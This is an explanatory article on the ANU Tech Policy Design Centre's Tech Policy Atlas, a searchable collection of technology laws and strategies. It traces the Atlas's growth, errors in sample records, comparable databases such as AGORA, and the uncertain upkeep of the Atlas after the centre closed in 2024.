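# The Tech Policy Atlas of the ANU Tech Policy Design Centre

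## What the Tech Policy Atlas is, why it was built and what it covers

The Tech Policy Atlas is a free, searchable online collection of technology laws, regulations, strategies and policies from governments around the world. Each record covers one document, such as a privacy statute or a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC), a research centre at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, built the collection. ANU closed the centre in late 2024. When the university last announced the Atlas's size, in November 2023, it had more than 5,000 records from 72 jurisdictions, which are countries or other bodies that make their own laws, such as the European Union. The ANU Library, which helps maintain the collection, lists it as the Global Tech Policy Atlas.

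Nearly all public information about the Atlas comes from the centre and the university, or from trade journalists working from their press releases. Agreement between two reports is therefore weak evidence, because both often repeat the same sentences.

### The centre and its director

In *VC's update* (2021), a letter to the university dated 10 September, ANU Vice-Chancellor Brian Schmidt wrote that Johanna Weaver would lead a new technology policy centre on campus. Weaver, a former commercial litigator and diplomat, had just finished a term as Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations, where countries were working out how existing international rules apply in cyberspace. According to iTnews' *ANU to set up a tech policy design centre*, the centre would work on four themes: people, power, democracy and data. The InnovationAus news report *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy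 centre* lists the questions behind these themes, including who owns personal data, how much power the largest technology companies hold, and how to limit the harm that disinformation and foreign interference do to democracy.

Accounts of the centre's founding date differ by a year. Riley's mid-2022 article *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run* puts it in September 2021, and Startup Daily also gives 2021, but ANU Reporter's *ANU invests in national tech policy capability* dates the centre to a pilot program in September 2022. The centre was already operating by the time of Riley's article, since its staff had shown senior public servants and technology executives a trial version of their Tech Policy Design Kit, a set of online guides to policymaking. ANU may have counted from a formal pilot that began a year after the centre did, or it may have printed the wrong year.

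The pilot succeeded, at least for a while, and on 7 February 2024 ANU (2024) announced that the centre had become permanent. The centre joined the College of Law. ANU listed the Atlas as a highlight of the pilot years, alongside two research reports and a podcast. It called the Atlas the world's most comprehensive open-source repository of its kind, but published no comparison with other collections to support that claim. Tanvi Nair, a research fellow at the centre, was the Atlas's lead researcher and project manager, according to the author note in Nair's *The Centre at 10 Series*.

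### The purpose

Weaver traced the idea for the centre to her years at the United Nations. In a late-2021 interview with auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet domain, she said that every country she had dealt with, big or small, was struggling to respond to the effects of technology, and that the lag between invention and regulation was harming society.

The Atlas deals with one practical part of that problem, the difficulty of finding other countries' policies. Officials drafting their country's first law on online abuse could learn a good deal from countries that already have one, but each government publishes on its own websites, and an outsider rarely knows which ministry or regulator is responsible for a given subject. Eco Voice's *Tech Policy Design Centre Launches Mission to Map the World's Technology Policy*, a repost of the centre's launch release, quotes Weaver as saying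 that knowing "which government website to go to" is one of the hardest parts of research on global tech policy. Her examples of what a user could now reach in a few clicks were consumer protection rules for online shopping in India, ethical frameworks for AI in Colombia and legislation on digital abuse in Tonga.

The Atlas is meant to help policymakers and researchers carry out independent, evidence-based research, according to the ANU Library's page for the collection, ANU Tech Policy Design Centre's *Global Tech Policy Atlas*. The centre described its aims more fully to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, where Weaver and Nair were to present the Atlas in October 2023. It wanted the Atlas to become the primary resource for independent researchers and for "governments with limited resources" (IGF 2023). A small Pacific state, for example, may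 have only a handful of officials for all of technology policy, while a large foreign ministry can pay staff or consultants to survey the law of thirty countries. The centre also hoped that users would identify good practice and find places where countries could align their rules.

This reflected a view of regulation that Weaver had held since the centre opened. She told auDA that many people hear "red tape" when someone mentions regulation, and that she did not blame them, given some of the hasty technology policies then appearing around the world. Well-designed policy, she said, rewards innovation and strengthens both democracy and national security. At the launch of the Atlas, she said it would support research that drives "better regulation, not just more regulation".

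The argument seems to be that lawmakers who can see how others handled a problem will borrow what suits them and avoid known mistakes. That is plausible, but lawmakers would also need to know whether those laws worked, which the Atlas does not show. It takes court records, enforcement figures and studies of the people affected to learn that, because the text of a law shows only what a government decided. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *ANU researchers publish Tech Policy Atlas*, wrote that the project would seek to evaluate the state of technology regulation, but the launch release promises only a snapshot of it and a way to compare documents.

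Comparing laws takes considerable judgement, as Nair's own writing on online safety law shows. Nair argued that such laws should define prohibited content narrowly, so that nobody can misuse them to suppress legitimate speech, and that citizens should be able to appeal against decisions that limit their freedom of expression. Two online safety laws could appear under the same subject heading in the Atlas but differ on these points, and a government looking for a model could copy either one.

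### How the Atlas grew

The Atlas has two reported launch dates. ANU's *World-leading atlas puts global tech policy on the map* (2023), published in November 2023, dates the release to 2022, but the centre publicised the Atlas as a new project in September 2023. The Eco Voice repost is dated September 2024, but Bushell-Embling reported the launch in the trade magazine *Technology Decisions* on 29 September 2023, with many of the same quotations.

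Other evidence makes an earlier, less publicised release plausible. Brookes, in *Researchers plot world's tech regulations*, reported at the launch that the centre's researchers had been working with partners around the world for over a year, so the work began in 2022 at the latest. The centre had also proposed its talk on the Atlas to the Internet Governance Forum well before the September publicity, since the talk appears in a list that IGF (2023) published ahead of a planning meeting on 10–12 July. The centre probably put a first version online in 2022 and waited to publicise it until the collection was larger, though ANU has not said what the 2022 version contained.

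At its September launch, the Atlas covered 36 countries and held over 2,000 entries. ARN, an Australian trade publication, printed the same figures in nearly the same words. In its description for the October talk, the centre promised to add 30 jurisdictions by the time the forum met, which would have brought the total to 66. On 7 November, four weeks after the talk, ANU announced that the Atlas had doubled from 36 to 72 jurisdictions and grown from 3,000 to more than 5,000 records. The centre exceeded its target but may have missed the date.

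| Point in time | Jurisdictions | Records | Average per jurisdiction | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 2022 | not given | not given | – | ANU |
| Publicised launch, September 2023 | 36 | over 2,000 | about 56 | Eco Voice |
| Starting point of the November 2023 expansion | 36 | 3,000 | about 83 | ANU |
| After the expansion, 7 November 2023 | 72 | more than 5,000 | about 69 | ANU |

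The two starting figures do not fit together well. Within six weeks the size of the 36-country Atlas went from "over 2,000" to 3,000, and the November release does not explain the change. "Over 2,000" could describe a collection of 2,900 records, but publicists seldom round down that far. The centre may have reused an old count in September. It may also have added about 1,000 records for the original 36 countries between the two releases, which would have required about 25 a day, including weekends. Or the two figures may count different things, such as documents in one case and separate versions or translations in the other.

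The two figures imply different patterns of growth, and the published totals don't show which is right. If the launch figure is correct, the Atlas gained 3,000 records along with its 36 new jurisdictions, and the average per jurisdiction rose from about 56 to about 69. If ANU's November figure is correct, it gained 2,000 records and the average fell from about 83 to about 69. In that case, the new jurisdictions came in with fewer documents each than the old ones had, as one might expect if the centre had started with the countries that regulate technology most.

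In May 2026 the library's page listed 2,126 items, close to the launch figure and well under half of the 5,000 that ANU had announced two and a half years earlier. The page has no note on the difference. The library may have received the early records but few of the later ones.

### What it covers

According to the library's description, the Atlas covers national policy, strategy, legislation and regulation. This breadth is useful because governments often act on a new technology long before they legislate. A country without any AI law may still have a national AI strategy or a set of ethical principles, which a collection of statutes alone would leave out. However, a count of records mixes binding and non-binding documents, so a country with forty records may have forty enforceable laws, or five laws and thirty-five strategies.

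In its description for the IGF talk, the centre divided the collection into 15 policy categories and mentioned communications regulation, privacy, cybersecurity, data protection, competition and consumer protection, and national security. Brookes says the collection ranges from cybersecurity and AI to media literacy and telecommunications. The centre's staff added cybercrime and online safety in their report on the forum. AI is therefore one of many subjects in the collection, which covers digital technology in general. This breadth may help readers interested in AI, because data protection and consumer laws in many countries bind the makers of AI systems without mentioning AI.

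The first 36 countries extended well beyond the largest economies. Weaver said at the launch that the United States, the European Union and China made the headlines, but that she was most amazed by how quickly many developing countries were responding to new technology in their own context. She named Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya, which had found and dealt with many of the gaps in their rules, and Fiji, which had introduced several bills on cybercrime, false information and online harms since 2016. These are her impressions as director, taken from a press release. Neither the release nor the reports that followed it give the number of documents the Atlas held for each country.

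When the Atlas expanded in November, ANU said that its 72 jurisdictions included "every leading tech power and every country in the Indo-Pacific". The release does not list the 72 or define either group. Which countries count as leading tech powers is a matter of opinion, and governments define the Indo-Pacific differently, with some ending it at India and others extending it to the east coast of Africa. At most, the claim means that each of these countries has an entry in the Atlas, which does not show that the Atlas holds all, or even most, of any country's technology policy.

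The averages don't show how the records are distributed across jurisdictions either. The mean would be about 69 records per jurisdiction if all 72 had about that many, but also if ten heavily documented jurisdictions had 300 each and the other 62 shared the remaining 2,000, at about 32 each. A researcher comparing Tonga with the United States would have a very different experience in each case.

To judge how evenly the Atlas covers jurisdictions, one would have to compare the number of records for each with the number of documents its government has issued that meet the centre's rules for inclusion. A small island state may have issued only a dozen documents on technology, so twelve records would cover it completely, whereas three hundred records for the United States could leave out a great deal.

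## How documents are collected, described and found

The centre's staff found some of the Atlas's documents and received others from users. Users could submit a single document through a form on the centre's website. On the library's page, the centre asks anyone with a larger batch to get in touch. According to ANU, the centre's researchers were reviewing submissions daily in November 2023. When they accepted a document, they labelled it, saved a copy and added it to the searchable collection.

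User submissions help because someone in Fiji will usually hear of a new Fijian rule before a researcher in Canberra does. They also make coverage uneven, since coverage of a country without contributors depends on what the staff can find in languages they read. The team's review guarded against duplicates, superseded versions and documents that had little to do with technology. In the launch release that Eco Voice reposted, Weaver said the team constantly checked submissions to keep everything "accurate and up to date". Neither she nor ANU said how many submissions there were, what share the team rejected, or whether a second person checked each new record.

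### What a record contains

According to the launch release, users can narrow a search by country, jurisdiction, category and type. Someone looking for Kenyan privacy statutes would choose Kenya, then privacy, then legislation. If a document's label is missing or wrong, filtering by that label will not find it. The centre did not explain how a country differs from a jurisdiction. The jurisdiction label may be meant for bodies such as the European Union, or for states and provinces.

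A record also has a date, a link to the government's own page and a PDF. Some records include a second link, to the Wayback Machine, a public service that saves copies of web pages. The government link lets readers confirm that a text is official and look for later amendments. Governments often reorganise their websites, and the PDF keeps the text available if the link breaks. The Wayback copy provides independent evidence of what the government's page contained if anyone doubts the PDF.

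ANU announced new "searching and sorting features" in November 2023 but did not describe them. It is unclear, for example, whether a search covers the full text of the PDFs or only titles and labels. A clause on facial recognition in a long policing statute would turn up only in a full-text search.

### An example: Colombia's ethical framework for AI

One of Weaver's examples at the launch was Colombia's ethical framework for AI. The ANU Library's copy of the Atlas lists it as *Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2020), by Consejeria Presidencial para asuntos economicos y transformacion digital, a presidential advisory office for economic affairs and digital transformation. A researcher opened the document on the presidency's website on 29 April 2022, and the library stored the PDF, an English translation, on 11 November. The record's labels are "Colombia", "Government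 Document" and "Bias and Discrimination in AI".

Users can find the Colombian document by filtering by country or searching titles for "ethical framework". But if they survey AI policy by choosing the plain subject label "Artificial Intelligence", they will miss it, because its record lacks that label. They will find an Australian discussion paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), whose record has it. The library stored the Australian paper nine months after the Colombian one, so the centre may have broadened its AI category without relabelling older records. The two identifiers, ColAI_29 and AusAI_147, both contain "AI", and the centre's interactive version may have grouped the documents together.

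The record's link to the government website ends in a long string of characters that looks like a temporary code from the site's security system, so it may not work for later visitors. The record has no Wayback link, so if the government link fails, the reader has only the PDF.

The date also needs checking, because the record has 2020 but Digital Watch's *Colombia's national AI policy* dates the ethical framework to 2021. The Atlas may hold an earlier draft. Digital Watch also reports that Colombia's national AI policy, published in February 2025, includes plans to update the framework. The record has no field for such a change, so a reader would have to learn of it elsewhere, for instance from the OECD's AI policy collection, which lists the 2025 policy.

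### Errors in other records

Nine of the library's records, covering Colombia, Tonga, India, China and Australia, show other problems that can occur. The sample is too small and not random enough to estimate an error rate.

Tonga's law on digital abuse was another of Weaver's launch examples. The Atlas lists it as the *Electronic Communications Abuse Act* (2020), from Tonga's Attorney-General's Office, but its government link leads to a file named "DefamationAct_3.pdf". The listed title is also slightly wrong. The law is the Legislative Assembly of Tonga's *Electronic Communication Abuse Offences Act 2020* (2020), and a search for that exact title would not match the Atlas's version. The king signed the Act on 25 February 2021, and it was to take effect on a date that Cabinet would announce. The record gives only the year 2020, so a reader can't tell from it whether the law is in force.

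The Atlas's record for Australia's *Competition and Consumer (Consumer Data Right) Rules* (2020) has a government link and a Wayback link with different register numbers. The Wayback link's number is F2018L00736. The Federal Register of Legislation gave a number nine lower to the *Telecommunications (Consumer Complaints Handling) Industry Standard 2018*, registered on 7 June 2018. The archived page is therefore almost certainly a different instrument from about the same time, and a reader who used it because the government link had died would reach the wrong rules. The record also shows that a researcher accessed the document in December 2021, so the centre was collecting material within months of opening.

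Three of the nine records have no country label: the Australian rules, an Indian draft policy on government data, and India Code's *The Consumer Protection Act* (2019). The library stored the first two on 30 October 2022, and the six records known to be later all have country labels. The centre probably fixed its template without updating the earlier records. Someone who filters the library's copy by India would miss the country's main consumer law.

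Other fields are inconsistent in small ways. The record for the Australian rules has one date with the day first and another with the month first, so the access date "5/2/2022" in the record for the Indian draft policy could mean 5 February or 2 May. The record for the *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) lists the author as the National People's Congress of the "Republic of China", which is Taiwan's official name.

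Out-of-date records are a bigger problem than typing errors. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill* (2022) entered the library's copy within a day of a researcher opening it, so the process could be fast. But its label is "Draft Legislation", and the record has no field for whether the bill passed, changed or lapsed. The ministry's *Draft India Data Accessibility & Use Policy* (2022) still had "ongoing" in its title in June 2026, four years after its release. A repealed law would look just like one in force. Lawyers would check the current status anyway, but a student counting the countries with a certain kind of law might not.

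### Missing rules and the meaning of "open-source"

Neither the library's collection page nor the centre's two press releases include a codebook, a published set of rules for which documents belong and how to classify them. The records suggest the rules are broad, since they include drafts, discussion papers and old general laws such as Tonga's *Computer Crimes Act* (Attorney-General's Office, 2003). Without a codebook, gaps are hard to interpret. If the Atlas has no Ghanaian document on online safety, Ghana may not have one, or the centre may have missed it or filed it under another subject.

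The centre did not publish a translation policy either. The titles of the Colombian framework and the Chinese cryptography law identify them as translations. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2016), but its title does not identify it as a translation, and the Atlas lists DigiChina as the author even though China's legislature passed the law. Each of these records has a single PDF, so a reader who doubts the English wording has to find the original elsewhere.

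Weaver called the Atlas "open-source" at its launch, and Brookes repeated the term. Open-source software is code published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Weaver seems to have meant something looser, because she immediately went on to say that the centre relied on contributions from users, and Brookes connected the term with free access to documents. The centre's announcements do not mention releasing the Atlas's code, or its data as a single file. Users can download PDFs one at a time from the library, but its collection page offers no bulk download. The licence field is blank in the record for India's consumer law, so anyone who wants to republish a document has to work out its copyright status from the original publisher's terms.

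### Three comparable databases

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a database that researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities opened in July 2024. It covers only AI and, unlike the Atlas, has published rules for what to include. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* describes its scope as laws, standards and similar documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. Staff leave out bills that mention AI only in passing and, generally, laws older than modern machine learning. For example, they exclude the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a regulation applying it to discriminatory AI.

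An AGORA annotator reads each document in full and decides which of 77 codes apply, such as "bias" or "evaluation". A second annotator then reviews the document and discusses any disagreements with the first. To test the method, the team gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.43 for the least consistent code. The centre published no such test for the Atlas. Arnold and colleagues complain that earlier trackers tend to omit their inclusion criteria and definitions, and that most are hard to download for analysis. This description fits the Atlas, although they do not name it.

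AGORA's weakness is its narrow coverage. At launch, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. Arnold and colleagues warn that the dataset is not comprehensive and will lean towards the United States for the foreseeable future.

Digital Policy Alert tracks each policy measure from draft and consultation to adoption and removal, and includes court rulings and enforcement actions. Its staff work from official sources and put every entry through a two-step review. They have documented over 16,000 policy changes in more than 50 jurisdictions since 2021. That figure is not comparable with the Atlas's 5,000 records, because a single law can count as several changes as it moves from draft to adoption.

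Digital Policy Alert can offer much more detail than the Atlas, as Weaver's third example, India's rules for online shopping, shows. Digital Policy Alert's entry, *Published Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules, 2020 including operating conditions for e-commerce operators*, gives the exact date of adoption (23 July 2020), the branch of government responsible and the kind of business affected. The Atlas's record for the related consumer law gives a year and two labels.

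The International Digital Policy Observatory, like the Atlas, is Australian. Researchers from the University of Sydney, the University of New South Wales and the University of Technology Sydney launched it in April 2024. The University of Sydney announced that the observatory would track 50 countries, starting with misinformation because the Australian parliament was considering a bill on the subject. AI regulation, online harms, cybersecurity and digital identity were to follow. According to the University of Sydney's *International Digital Policy Observatory*, the database is partly automated, and a policy search also returns related news and academic work.

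The table matches some research questions to the database whose design suits them best.

| Research question | Best starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What laws does Tonga have on computer crime and online abuse? | Tech Policy Atlas | It includes small Pacific states and older general laws |
| What did India's 2022 data protection bill propose? | Tech Policy Atlas | It has a saved copy of the draft |
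| How many US federal AI laws from 2020 to 2023 provide for testing of AI systems? | AGORA | It covers all such laws from those years and has a code for evaluation |
| How long do governments take to turn draft data rules into law? | Digital Policy Alert | It dates each stage |
| How have journalists and scholars responded to a country's misinformation rules? | International Digital Policy Observatory | It links policies to news and research |

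The Atlas is best for finding and reading particular documents, especially from countries that other databases cover poorly. It is poorly suited to counting documents, because a count needs consistent labels and clear rules about which documents to include. It is also a poor guide to which documents are in force today.

### Was there no central repository before?

At the September 2023 launch, Weaver said that "until now there was no central repository" where researchers, industry leaders and policymakers could see how and where governments were making technology policy. AGORA and the Sydney observatory opened the following year, but Digital Policy Alert counts against her claim. It was already operating in August 2022, when it produced its first report, *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, with Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy. The Atlas's own first release was also in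 2022, however, so the two may have appeared only months apart.

How much this weakens Weaver's claim depends on how broad Digital Policy Alert was in September 2023, which its current totals don't show. It may have covered far fewer countries then. It advertises a record of policy changes based on official sources and doesn't mention saved copies. Weaver worded her claim too broadly, but the Atlas may well have been the first free collection of saved documents to cover technology policy in general and include small states. The University of Sydney made a similar claim seven months later, when it called its observatory the world's first comprehensive, open-source and freely accessible database of its kind.

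## Who has used the Atlas and who has maintained it

The centre built the Atlas for policymakers and researchers, but there is very little public evidence that either group used it. A listing in a resource guide would show that somebody outside the centre knew of the Atlas and thought it worth recommending. A citation in a paper or submission would show that an author had consulted it for a particular point. A study that took its data from the Atlas would be better evidence, because researchers who build a sample from a collection have to trust its coverage and labels. The makers of AGORA used other collections in a similar way. According to Arnold and colleagues, AGORA's staff looked for candidate documents in lists kept by the OECD and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, among others, and then checked each one against AGORA's own rules.

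The best evidence would be a traceable effect on a government decision. For example, a ministry might credit the Atlas in a consultation paper for leading it to a foreign law whose definitions it borrowed.

### The evidence of use

The only evidence of use that a short search found was REPHRAIN's *Tech Policy Atlas*, an undated web listing from a UK research centre that studies online privacy and harm. Its one-sentence description calls the Atlas a "one-stop-shop" for policy documents from 72 jurisdictions. ANU used the same phrase and figures when it announced the expansion of November 2023, so the listing must date from about then or later, and whoever compiled it probably copied the university's publicity. REPHRAIN evidently thought its readers might want the Atlas, but the listing doesn't assess how well the Atlas works or indicate that anyone at REPHRAIN had used it for research.

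The centre's other work did reach a parliament. In March 2024 the Allens Hub, a research group on technology law at the University of New South Wales, gave evidence to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry about AI. A month later it sent the committee the papers that had come up at the hearing. UNSW Allens Hub's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) refers the committee to the centre's website and attaches two of its reports, *Tending the Tech Ecosystem* and *Cultivating Coordination*, along with a 2013 paper on technology assessment and a University of Zurich position paper on AI law. The Hub was recommending the centre's research, and its answers are not evidence that anyone had used the Atlas, though a committee member who visited the website might have come across it there.

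When Arnold and colleagues introduced AGORA in 2024, they listed existing efforts to track AI law and policy, including the OECD's observatory, the AI Standards Hub and compilations by several advocacy groups, but not the Atlas. This omission counts slightly against the Atlas, because people building a database of AI law had good reason to look for others, and the Atlas had been getting publicity for months. However, their list covers AI trackers and they did not present it as complete, so they may have known of the Atlas and considered it too general to include.

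The search found no academic paper, library guide or Wikipedia article that cites the Atlas, no study that uses it as a data source, and no government paper that names it. However, the search was quick and could easily have missed a law review article or a ministry's discussion paper. It covered only two research databases, a preprint server and the medical index PubMed, neither of which holds much legal scholarship, and it did not cover government papers systematically.

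Even a thorough search might miss most of the Atlas's users, so the lack of citations is weak evidence that nobody consulted it. Someone who finds Tonga's law on electronic abuse through the Atlas will normally cite only the law. Officials' use is even harder to trace, since much of their research goes into internal briefings.

The citation record is better evidence that few scholars used the Atlas as a dataset, because they would have had to name it when explaining how they chose their documents. Low use of this kind would not be surprising, since the centre published neither a codebook nor a way to download the whole collection. Visit and download figures would be a better measure of ordinary use than citations, but none have been found. ANU called the Atlas "indispensable" in its November 2023 announcement, but the university was praising its own product, and the claim is not evidence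 of how many people relied on it.

### From permanent centre to closure

While the centre existed, its own staff maintained the Atlas and the ANU Library stored copies of documents. The arrangement looked secure in February 2024, when ANU made the centre permanent. The dean of law, Anthony Connolly, promised it "an institutional home", and a new nine-member advisory board met for the first time.

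According to ANU Reporter, the centre planned a larger research program and a university curriculum in technology policy for that year. The article mentions the Atlas only as a highlight of the pilot years. That may mean little, since routine upkeep rarely makes the news. But ANU does not seem to have announced any further expansion of the Atlas after November 2023, and from early 2024 the centre publicly focused on teaching and new research.

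The permanent centre lasted less than a year. In October 2024 ANU announced that it might cut up to 600 jobs. Capital Brief's *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite* reported that the university had an operating deficit of $250 million and attributed it to years of financial mismanagement, made worse by lost income from international students during the pandemic. Genevieve Bell, who had succeeded Schmidt as vice-chancellor, confirmed that ANU would become smaller. The centre's staff learned that it would close at the end of the month. Weaver called this the "end of a chapter" and said the work would continue outside the university.

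On 20 January 2025, Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) reported the launch of the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi), an independent non-profit in Canberra. Weaver founded it with Zoe Jay Hawkins, a former government adviser on communications and foreign policy, and Sunita Kumar, an entrepreneur. Its money came from two federal departments and from technology companies, including Atlassian, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Weaver argued that drawing on government, industry and philanthropy would protect the institute's independence because no single group could capture it.

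The two launch articles describe the break with ANU differently. Startup Daily attributes the centre's closure to cost cutting. Information Age says the institute was "spun out" of ANU after three years of incubation, which makes the closure sound planned. The magazine's publisher, the Australian Computer Society (ACS), was one of the institute's funders and had a reason to prefer the more positive account. Capital Brief reported that the university had closed the centre to save money, which fits Startup Daily's account better.

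This difference matters for the Atlas because a planned spin-off would normally settle who gets each database, domain name and staff contract, whereas a centre that closes within weeks may not. Neither launch article mentions the Atlas, though much else moved, as the table shows.

| Part of the centre's work | At ANU, February 2024 | At the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Weaver as founding director | Weaver as chief executive |
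| Outside advisers | Advisory board of nine | At least six of the nine, as directors or special advisers |
| Teaching | Plans for a technology policy curriculum | Plans for professional courses for policymakers, with support from ACS |
| Podcast | *Tech Mirror* | *Tech Mirror*, with an episode on the institute's 2026 AI work |
| Tech Policy Atlas | Highlight of the pilot | Absent from both launch articles |

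Two ANU professors and an executive of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, were the only board members not named among the institute's directors and advisers, so most of the centre's wider circle stayed with Weaver. It is less clear what happened to the people who did the daily work on the Atlas. Nair, who had managed it, was not one of the three founders, and the launch articles do not list the institute's other staff.

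### Does the institute run the Atlas now?

It remains unclear who has used and maintained the Atlas. The Tech Policy Design Institute's main project in 2026 was a method for rating a country's strength in 103 areas of AI, which it published with a full assessment of Australia. On the web page for *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026), the institute invites other countries to apply the method and promises a digital version. The page's introduction to the method does not mention the Atlas, although a government rating itself against others might well want to read their AI policies.

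A single page is weak evidence about a whole website, and the institute's logo is a slight hint to the contrary. It sits in a website folder named "anu", so the institute probably took over the centre's site design when it left. If so, it may have kept the Atlas's pages too. That would keep the Atlas online, but someone would still have to add documents.

In May 2026 the library's page still linked to the interactive Atlas at the centre's old web address, which differs from the institute's. The dates of the newest records would be a better test of whether the Atlas is up to date than whether the link works, because a website can stay online for years after its last revision. A maintained Atlas would include Colombia's national AI policy of February 2025 and Australia's National AI Plan of the same year, since both are clearly within its scope and both countries were already in the collection.

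The Atlas would not be unusual if its upkeep had stopped. Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many trackers of AI law appeared to be "maintained inconsistently, if at all". Funders like to launch things, and a new database gives them something to announce, while routine checks of government links do not. An institute that depends on contributions from many companies and departments has the same incentive to favour reports, which it can finish and show to them, over a database of laws that always needs updating.

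### The library's copy

The ANU Library holds a copy of part of the Atlas, which will survive whatever the institute does. The copy has 2,126 items, about 43% of the announced 5,000. There are several possible explanations for the gap, but all are inferences.

The simplest explanation is that the centre deposited the first version of the Atlas and little afterwards, since the library's total is so close to the launch figure that ARN reported. The library was storing records in October 2022 and received the Australian discussion paper on AI around August 2023. These dates would also fit if deposits stopped soon after that. The centre upgraded the Atlas's interface in the November expansion, and it may have begun keeping files on its own system then instead of in the library.

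Another possibility is that the library holds only records with a file attached. The centre may have listed some documents by link alone, for example where a government published its law as a web page or where copyright was doubtful, leaving the library with no file to store. The Atlas may also have counted each amendment or translation as a separate record, while the library grouped them into one item.

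The country labels in the library's copy could help decide between these explanations. If deposits stopped before the expansion, about half of the 72 jurisdictions should be missing. If the library left out records without files, nearly all 72 should be there, each with some gaps. The early records without country labels would make the count slightly less accurate, but probably not enough to hide a difference that large. The collection's front page also lists recent submissions, which shows when the last document arrived.

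If the library has only the early records, nearly 2,900 later ones depend on the project's own website. If that site went offline, most of the laws would survive on government pages, but the centre's work of finding, labelling and copying them would be lost. The loss would mainly affect records for the countries added in November 2023. These probably include small island states whose documents are hard to find elsewhere, since that expansion completed the Atlas's claimed coverage of the Indo-Pacific.

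The documents that reached the library are fairly safe. A project website needs someone to pay for its domain name and hosting and to repair its software, and this support tends to end with the project. The library preserves documents as part of its ordinary work, on systems it runs for many other collections. The Atlas collection also has a permanent identifier, a registered number that a lookup service converts into the page's current address. If the library moves its website, staff can update the registered address so that old references using the identifier still work. The library belongs to the university whose deficit led to the centre's closure, so its budget could also be cut, but a university is far less likely to close its library than a small research centre.

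Preserving a collection does not keep it current. The library can hold Colombia's ethical framework for AI indefinitely, but if Colombia replaces the framework, someone has to notice, find the new text, add it and mark the old one as superseded. Librarians do not normally follow legislation in 72 jurisdictions. The centre's researchers did, but they lost their centre in 2024.

If it takes five minutes to open a government's page and check whether a document has changed, one pass through 5,000 records would take about 417 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work for one person, without adding any new laws. User contributions could reduce the searching, but someone still has to review each one. In May 2026, the library page still had an invitation to contribute, about a year and a half after ANU closed the Tech Policy Design Centre. It is unclear who, if anyone, now reads the contributions.
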